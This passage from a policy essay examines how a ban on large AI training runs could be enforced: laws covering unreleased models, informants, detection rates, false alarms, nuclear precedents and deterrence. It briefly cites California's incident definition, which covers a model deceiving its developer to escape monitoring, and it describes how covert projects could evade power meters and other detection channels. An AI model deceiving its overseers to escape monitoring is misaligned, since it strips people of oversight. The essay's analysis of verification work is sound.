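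The hardest of these objections to answer is that training will need less compute over time. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that inspectors track and monitor each chip individually, so the method does not stop working at any particular cluster size. They accept that enforcement will cost more as more people become able to break the rules, and that stealing enough chips in transit will become easier. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume rapid progress in training methods and still think verification can work.

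Both replies are stronger for chips already in the register than for chips that never entered it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a dangerous run that takes 1,000 H100s for a month today would take about 330 next year and 110 the year after. To rule out such a run, the register would have to become about three times as accurate each year, even if the world stopped making chips.

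## Informants and laws that apply before a sale

Many legal duties start when a company puts a product on the market, so a developer that never sells its model can avoid them. Newer AI laws in the EU, California and New York also cover some models used only internally. But a developer willing to hide a training run can also ignore a duty to report it. An authority would then have to hear about the run from someone who worked on it, supplied it or knew the people involved.

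Regulators of some other dangerous technologies get information much earlier. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing.

### The case for watching unreleased models

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most capable models will exist first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot examine them. Before selling a model, a company usually tests it and adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. It has less reason to do either before its own staff use the model, and safeguards can make a model less useful. The company may therefore discover what the model can do only by using it.

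Competition could also lead companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more for internal research than as a product, and selling access to it could help competitors catch up. Apollo thinks that some models may only ever be used internally.

The evidence for this trend is thin, as Apollo acknowledges, because companies disclose little about internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These examples show delays rather than decisions never to release. Safe Superintelligence may be a better example because it says it plans to build a single product, a safe superintelligence,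 so any weaker models it trained along the way would probably stay inside the company.

Developers can reply that keeping a model in-house is sometimes the cautious choice. OpenAI used an early version of Voice Engine to do safety research and design its safeguards, which Apollo commends. Rules on internal models could also burden ordinary research, since a company may use the same model for daily work and for experiments. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, TechNet and other industry groups opposed California's bill unless legislators amended it, though some groups may not have updated their positions after late changes. The final act lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish and keeps their reports on internal use out of public records.

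### Which laws reach a model that nobody sells

| Law | Status | What triggers it | Does it reach an unsold model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Placing a model on the market or putting a system into service; notification at 10^25 FLOP | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU; probably not, if the company only trains it |
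| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Starting to train a model meant to exceed 10^26 FLOP; many duties also require revenue above $500 million | Yes, but mainly at large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same two thresholds, plus activity in New York | Yes, but mainly at large companies |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, introduced in September 2025 | Developing an advanced AI system for use in commerce | On paper, but its main sanction applies only to a release |

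The EU act includes a duty that can apply during training. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the notification may be due before training is complete. Developers can give notice this early because they allocate computing power for large runs in advance, as the act's preamble explains (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

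It is unclear whether a developer with no plans to sell owes this notification. In the Future of Life Institute's annotated text of the act, the definition of a provider covers a developer that places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. The act also excludes research, testing and development before either step. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exclusion remained after the amendments of July 2026. A developer that trained a model and only stored it could therefore argue that it was not yet a provider.

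That argument is much weaker once the company uses the model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) says it is an open question whether the law applies to internal models, but concludes that it probably does when a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading. It describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but not for those with systemic risk.

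A separate exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo considers it narrow, and a company using a model to speed up work on its next commercial model would probably not qualify. So the act would probably cover an unsold 10^25 FLOP model that a company used in its Paris office, but not the same model if the company trained it in France and stored it without using it. Kwon and Casper point out that even for models in use, European regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Detailed reports on a model's abilities are due when it goes on the market.

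California's Senate Bill 53 can apply as soon as training starts, because it defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model intended to use more than 10^26 FLOP. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains the full text.

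All frontier developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Training a model in secret does not in itself count as an incident.

The law still depends partly on sales, because a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with rich investors and no product might have almost no revenue, however much computing power it used. Such a company would not have to submit the internal-use summaries, and the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

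New York's law uses the same two thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also forbids large frontier developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The word "develop" means that this duty covers training. But the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, not its models, so a company that had filed could still train one in secret. The law also applies only to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so it would not cover a secret government project.

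The federal bill would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also bar developers from releasing a system unless they comply, but Kwon and Casper find no way to enforce the bill against a system that never leaves the developer's custody. Any scheme for government testing before release has a similar weakness, because withholding approval does not affect a developer that plans no release.

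The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. The EU and state laws also have higher compute thresholds than the strictest proposed ban. The draft treaty would forbid a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, which is about a tenth of the size that triggers notification in the EU and a hundredth of the size that the two state laws cover.

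### What a reporting duty can do

A regulator can demand documents only from a developer it knows about. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because the regulator cannot demand the facts that would show that the law covers a company, such as how much computation it used, until it knows that the law covers that company. They conclude that under the federal bill a company could run a powerful internal system for years without detection, unless an insider spoke or the company released the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar criticism of California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

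A reporting duty is still useful because it creates an offence that is fairly easy to prove. A prosecutor who might otherwise have to show that a secret model was dangerous only has to show that the developer was covered by the duty and did not report. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York will publish a list of developers that have filed, so anyone who learns of a large training run in the state can check whether the developer is on it.

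The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $200 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.5% of that. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter anyone who can afford the run, so the offence is more useful as grounds for an investigation.

Reporting also creates written records. A company that files has to keep its statements consistent with its chip purchases, electricity bills and earlier reports. Both states also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that files nothing avoids creating those records, but its lawyers, lenders and investors may ask why the filing is missing.

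The duty to report also makes it easier for employees to speak up. California protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the reporting law or poses a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who cannot tell whether a model could cause a catastrophe may still know that the company failed to report something it should have.

### What an informant could know and prove

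A customer can test a car without having any connection to the company that made it. When an AI model has not been sold, the nearest substitute for that customer is someone who has seen part of the work on it.

| Person | What they might know | Evidence they could bring | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | The model's size and how much data it has processed | Training logs, code, saved weights | Whether the company declared the run |
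| Data-centre technician | The number and type of chips, and how busy they are | Serial numbers, photographs, repair records | What the chips are computing |
| Chip, cooling or cloud supplier | What the customer bought or rented, and where it is | Invoices, delivery records, usage logs | The purpose of the purchase |
| Former colleague | Which specialists have left for jobs they won't discuss | Names, messages, job offers | Anything that happens inside the building |

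An engineer could provide better evidence than a published model, because the model's weights do not show how many tokens it was trained on. With a log listing 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, investigators could estimate the run at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, possibly while it was still under way.

However, a tip is harder to check than a test of a product. Another laboratory could rent a Jetta and repeat the West Virginia team's measurements, but it has no similar way to check an employee's memory of a meeting. The employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and the documents may be forgeries. The reporter investigating Theranos could check former employees' claims by ordering blood tests, which the company sold to the public. To check a tip about an unsold model, an authority would usually need an inspection.

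An employee of a secret training project may also have to approach an authority that suspects nothing. In the Volkswagen case, regulators already had test results and were asking about them when an employee departed from the company's script in August 2015. Employees do sometimes come forward unprompted, and they were the largest single group among those who revealed big American frauds that management had not disclosed.

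### Existing channels and protections

California's AI law gives informants the most detailed protection of the laws compared here. A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company punishes the employee, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

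But covered employees are only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who replaces broken chips would probably not qualify. The act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. The AI provisions do not mention contractors or suppliers, and they do not protect disclosures to a journalist or an international body. They also do not apply to a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP.

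New York's act has no equivalent protections, according to Kwon and Casper. In the EU, the AI Act's preamble extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. An employee would still have to decide whether a secret training run was a breach, which is hard because lawyers disagree about whether the act applies before the company uses the model.

### What treaty proposals add

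The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect a much wider group: employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, and any family members and close associates at risk. Informants could report planned or completed violations, including hidden chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them, and a state that mistreated them would violate the treaty. They could report anonymously to an international technical body as well as to their own governments.

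A domestic whistleblower law is of little use to someone whose own government runs the secret project. Scher and colleagues identify this gap in the international nuclear inspection system, which encourages people to report but does not protect informants from their own state. Their draft would have member states offer asylum, travel documents and safe transit to informants and their families. One precedent is a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

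Getting an informant out of the country is harder than offering asylum. Someone who works on a secret military project may be unable to travel, and applying for their family's passports could attract attention. Leaders could also encourage people in their own countries to report violations. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it, and cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

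Money could persuade some people to inform who would not otherwise take the risk. Scher models rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If California paid 30% of its maximum fine, the informant would get $300,000, which might not compensate for losing a career in AI. If a government ran the project, there might be no fine to share, so the reward would have to come from a fund. The draft treaty does not promise payment, partly because governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

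Interviews would reach people who would never volunteer information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they think only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development. The US and China could interview these researchers and keep track of where they work. If everyone has regular interviews, attending one does not make anyone look like an informant. The draft would allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This safeguard is reasonable, but few people would reveal a government's secret project in front of one of its officials.

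Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a covert project or to offer it chips. These would make it riskier for a real project to approach strangers, although its leaders could still rely on people they already knew. Of the 28 methods in his catalogue, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective at finding covert projects. He bases this judgement on their use in other fields, since nobody has tried them against a ban on AI training.

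### When the staff will not talk

The main objection is that a small or ideologically committed team may contain no informants. Its members might believe the ban is wrong, or that an enemy will build the model first. A ban would also change who does the work. Scher informally estimates that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. The people who continued would be those least troubled by breaking the law and probably least likely to report it. A reward or a promise of asylum would do little to persuade them to inform.

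Even a loyal team has to deal with outsiders. Neighbours complained about the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's buildings, and police traced purchases of sarin ingredients to companies the sect controlled. A covert AI project needs chips, electricity and repairs from suppliers who may not share the team's beliefs. Former colleagues may also notice when several specialists in large training runs leave for jobs they can't explain.

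This reply is strongest for large projects. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice an effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a few people using common hardware might go unnoticed. A cloud company may see nothing odd in an order for a thousand chips, and is more likely to report one if the law specifies what to look for. A specialist's unexplained new job is also weak evidence, because many lawful AI companies are secretive.

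AI may also reduce the number of potential informants. Scher expects that by the time an international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. A covert project would then need fewer of the specialists whose absence former colleagues would notice. It would still need people to supply, install and repair its chips, but they might not know what the chips were computing.

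## Whether detection comes in time

The public learned of Volkswagen's software about seven years after the first rigged cars went on sale, and regulators could still block new sales and press for recalls. An authority that discovers a finished AI model may be too late, because the developer may already have copied or used the weights. To prevent that, the authority has to find the project while it is under way, and a covert training run in an existing building might last only three months.

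### What late exposure can still prevent

Copying a model is quick. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit internet connection would take about six hours. Officers who raid the building can seize the chips and the original file, but they can't be sure no other copy exists.

By the time a covert project is detected, a rival may also have stolen a copy of the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organisations with more than 1,000 people that can run years-long operations. A hidden private project could hardly ask the police for protection against them. If they stole the weights, they would still have the model even if the developer were punished.

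Late exposure still has some value. An authority can shut down the cluster, stop the developer from training a stronger successor, and warn likely victims. Anyone with a copy of the weights still needs hardware to run them. But Wasil and colleagues set a stricter standard for a ban. They ask for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage.

### The stages of a covert project

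| Stage | How long it might take | Best chances of noticing it | What an authority can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Months or years | Chip registers, customs and bank records, dealers | The whole project |
| Building a site | 18 to 30 months, or far less in an existing building | Satellite images, suppliers, construction workers, new power connections | Training |
| Training | Weeks or months | Staff, power use, stray agents on the web | A finished model |
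| Use | Indefinite | Victims, customers, unexplained results | Further use and the next model |

Discovery would be most useful during the first stage, but trade investigations often take longer than a training run. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that traders had diverted 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $31,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 430 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten weeks. A buyer who had gathered that many chips in one place could have broken the strictest proposed ban well before the report appeared.

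Outsiders have more time and more to look at while a data centre is being built. Teague and colleagues consider this the best stage to look, even for a data centre on the seabed. For data centres on land, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the records of companies that supply specialised components and inspecting declared data centres for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster.

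Some preparatory research would be almost impossible to notice. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need a bigger and more conspicuous cluster.

Once training starts, the chance of quick detection depends mainly on whether the site is declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal training that an operator had hidden among inference, which is the running of finished models for users. The method caught most disguised runs within a day. It still missed about one in seven runs that used the best disguise after a day, but that disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. Such a meter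 cannot help at a site that nobody knows about, so a developer planning to cheat has good reason to use a hidden site.

### Detection rates and the length of a project

Suppose that a hidden project faces the same small chance of discovery every day. If r is the rate of discovery per year and T is the project's length in years, the chance that an authority finds it in that time is

1 − e^(−rT)

This is the earlier formula for many independent testers, with periods of time instead of testers. If we divide the project into n short periods, each with a chance rT/n of discovery, the chance of escaping discovery in all of them is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the periods get shorter.

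Nobody has measured the rate at which covert projects are discovered. If it were 0.3 a year, a project that spends 18 months building a data centre and three months training would have a 41% chance of discovery before it finishes. A three-month run in an existing hidden site would have a 7% chance.

| Assumed rate per year | Three-month run | 21-month build and run | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
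| 0.1 | 2% | 16% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 53% | 99% | Over 99% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for better odds than these. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models the risk that secret weapons programmes escape discovery, cites the agency's target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. To reach 90%, r would have to be about 1.3 a year for the 21-month project and about 9.2 for the three-month run, some thirty times the assumed rate. The IAEA's figure is a goal for material that inspectors already track, so applying it to secret enrichment plants as well, as the paper's model does, is optimistic.

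Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the chance of catching the three-month run. If most discoveries happen during construction, the rate might be 0.34 a year while the site is being built and 0.06 during training. The 21-month project would still have a 41% chance of discovery, because 0.34 × 1.5 + 0.06 × 0.25 equals 0.3 × 1.75. But the chance for the three-month run would fall from 7% to 1.5%.

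The authority also needs time to act. Japanese police took nearly four months to search Aum Shinrikyo's plant after they had chemical evidence against the sect. If an authority needs two months to get from discovery to a raid, it must discover the project at least two months before training ends to stop it. At a constant detection rate of 0.3 per year, this delay lowers the chance of stopping the 21-month project from 41% to 38%, and the chance of stopping the three-month run from 7% to about 2%.

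### Why weak channels don't simply add up

An authority would not rely on a single method. If it has several independent channels with chances p₁, p₂ and so on of finding a project in time, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Four independent channels, each with a 20% chance of detecting a given project, would together find 59% of projects. Wasil and colleagues compare combining channels to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

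In practice, detection channels often fail together because the same choice can defeat several of them. Keeping a site small, for instance, makes satellite images, electricity records and informants all less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations need less hardware. A government that runs its own secret project can also obstruct several channels at once.

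Suppose half of all covert projects are large and half are small, and each of the four channels finds 38% of the large ones but only 2% of the small ones. Each channel still finds 20% on average. Together they find 85% of the large projects and 8% of the small ones, or about 46% overall. An authority that looked only at the averages would expect to find 59% and would be overconfident, especially about small projects.

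Channels can also reinforce each other. Analysts may use a shipping record to choose which satellite image to examine, and the image may justify an inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspected secret sites. Those agencies would struggle to convince other countries without the IAEA's investigation. If each channel does a different part of the job, losing one can make the others much less useful.

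### How false alarms use up time

Like the tax inspector looking for secret models, an authority searching for rare hidden sites would get mostly false alarms. Imagine 10,000 buildings that could hold a cluster, ten of which do. A test flags 90% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It will flag about 109 sites:

- 9 of the 10 hidden clusters
- about 100 of the 9,990 innocent buildings

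Only about one in twelve flagged sites is a real cluster. The authority has still narrowed its search from 10,000 buildings to 109, but if its inspectors can visit five sites a week, checking them all will take about 22 weeks. During a three-month training run, they would visit roughly 65 sites and find about five of the nine real clusters.

False alarms are less of a problem for large facilities because there are fewer of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide. If that is right, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about five false alarms, plus some from other heavy users of electricity.

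Baker describes how nuclear inspectors and epidemiologists handle this problem. They screen everything with a cheap test, then apply a slower, more reliable one to whatever looks suspicious. In the example, a second test with the same accuracy would leave about nine sites, eight of them real. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both could flag a cryptocurrency mine, because it has the cooling equipment and electricity use of an AI data centre, and only a visit would clear it.

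Even an experienced inspectorate can take a long time to resolve suspicions. The IAEA reported for 2021 that it was still evaluating whether 60 states had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Those 60 were among the 132 states that had accepted its stronger inspection rules, which Baker says let inspectors visit many locations at 24 hours' notice.

### Estimates for hidden AI projects

The AI Futures Project is one of the few groups to have estimated how much time an authority would have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, summarises the group's proposal for a joint US–Chinese agreement. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. It expects large data centres to be hard to hide, and would trace the remaining chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

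The plan assumes that China might hide the other 1.5% and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it could. The forecasters calculate that this project would need more than ten years to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. At the assumed discovery rate of 0.3 a year, an authority would have a 95% chance of finding it by then. Doubling T raises the chance of detection as much as doubling r, so slowing a hidden project down is as useful as searching harder for it.

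The ten-year figure is a judgement about a hypothetical agreement, and it could be badly wrong if training methods improve quickly or the hidden project can copy lawful research. The plan's assumption about hidden chips may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3% of the world's stock, twice the plan's figure for chips that would stay hidden. However, a joint search with China would probably find some of the smuggled chips.

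Ten years is also the time to a particular catastrophe, but a hidden project could break a compute threshold much sooner. In Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day and 10^27 in a little over three months. An authority could therefore miss these violations and still find the project years before the outcome the forecasters fear most. Whether that counts as "in time" depends on how dangerous a 10^27 FLOP model would be.

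Another approach is to estimate how much a cheater could do before discovery. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made similar rough estimates for nuclear arms, of the largest secret stockpile or production programme that might escape notice. If covert AI training is discovered at a constant rate of r per year, discovery takes 1/r years on average, or about 3.3 years when r is 0.3. A thousand hidden H100s running for that long would do about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the strictest proposed limit.

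### How long secret nuclear programmes stayed hidden

Secret nuclear programmes offer some evidence, though it is patchy. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade them to acquire any. The IAEA's original inspection rules concentrated on declared sites, and its inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Even so, all the weapons programmes that used such facilities were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. Iraq came close enough that other states agreed to much stronger inspections.

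As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making bomb material under the stronger rules, so the rules were nearly untested. Inspectors had used them to detect undeclared activities in Iran, but it was unclear how long after the activities the detection came.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* describes two nuclear facilities that the US did not discover on its own. The US learned about a reactor in Syria, which Israel destroyed in 2007, only when Israel told it. North Korea built a uranium enrichment plant that nobody outside the country detected until it showed the plant to a visiting Stanford professor.

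Knowing about a site may not reveal what is inside it. Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona grew out of a secret agreement with France in 1957. A six-storey plant for extracting plutonium lay under the complex, and very few people on either side of the agreement knew about it, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that earlier warning about Israel's programme would have given other governments more options.

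Intelligence agencies have a better overall record than these cases suggest. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War intelligence assessments with what countries were actually doing. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. From the 1960s on, underestimates of a country's progress were ten times as common as overestimates. The exaggerated claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a notorious exception.

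Bollfrass also found that estimates were more accurate where the IAEA inspected more strictly, even if inspectors checked only declared sites. That is a good reason to monitor declared data centres as well as search for hidden ones. Programmes that relied heavily on imports were harder to assess, although international trade might be expected to make them easier to track. A covert AI project that smuggled its chips might be similarly hard to assess.

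None of this gives a detection rate that can be carried over to AI. Accurate estimates may come late, and the record may leave out secrets that were never discovered. The difference in duration matters even more. An authority with a detection rate of 0.3 a year would find 95% of ten-year weapons programmes but only 7% of three-month training runs.

Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and the plants to process it. Unlike a trained AI model, plutonium cannot be copied, so a state with enough for one bomb has to produce more to build another.

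Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about rules for large-scale training, if governments prepare. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting AI inspections with an incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly when they have the political will.

### Who would be deterred

A moderate chance of discovery can stop a project from starting if the people in charge have enough to lose. Suppose a listed company expects a secret model to bring in $5 billion, but would lose $20 billion in fines, contracts and share value if an authority found out. The company would expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of discovery exceeded 25%. At the assumed rate of discovery, it would reject the 21-month project, which has a 41% chance of being discovered, but might accept the three-month run, which has a 7% chance. Its executives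 might still refuse the shorter run if they personally faced prison.

A criminal group has less to lose. Suppose it expects to gain $100 million and has $50 million in chips and other assets that the police could seize. If discovery comes after the group has profited, even certain discovery leaves it $50 million ahead. If discovery comes early enough to prevent the profit too, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds two-thirds. The members also risk prison, but they may already live with that risk. Early detection is much more important against criminals because stopping the project may work even if the threat of punishment doesn't deter them.

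For a state, the penalty depends on what other states are willing to do. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, but North Korea eventually built nuclear weapons even though the IAEA's first inspections had found that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Ideological groups are hard to deter because they may value the model more than anything an authority could take away.

Deterrence can reduce the number of undetected projects more than better searching would. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the total risk is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one escapes detection, added up over time. If ten groups each attempt the 21-month project, about six will escape at a detection rate of 0.3. Deterring five of the ten would halve that number. The authority would have to more than double its detection rate, to about 0.7, to achieve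 the same reduction without deterrence. Scher expects a ban to sharply reduce research effort, which would help in the same way, but cautions that this depends on whether people find the enforcement credible.

Deterrence depends on the risk that the developer perceives, but it can fail once cheating has begun, as it did at Volkswagen. Employees there knew in 2014 how large the fines might be, but coming clean would have meant admitting what they had already done. An authority could encourage covert developers to confess by promising much lighter penalties to those who do so before training is finished.
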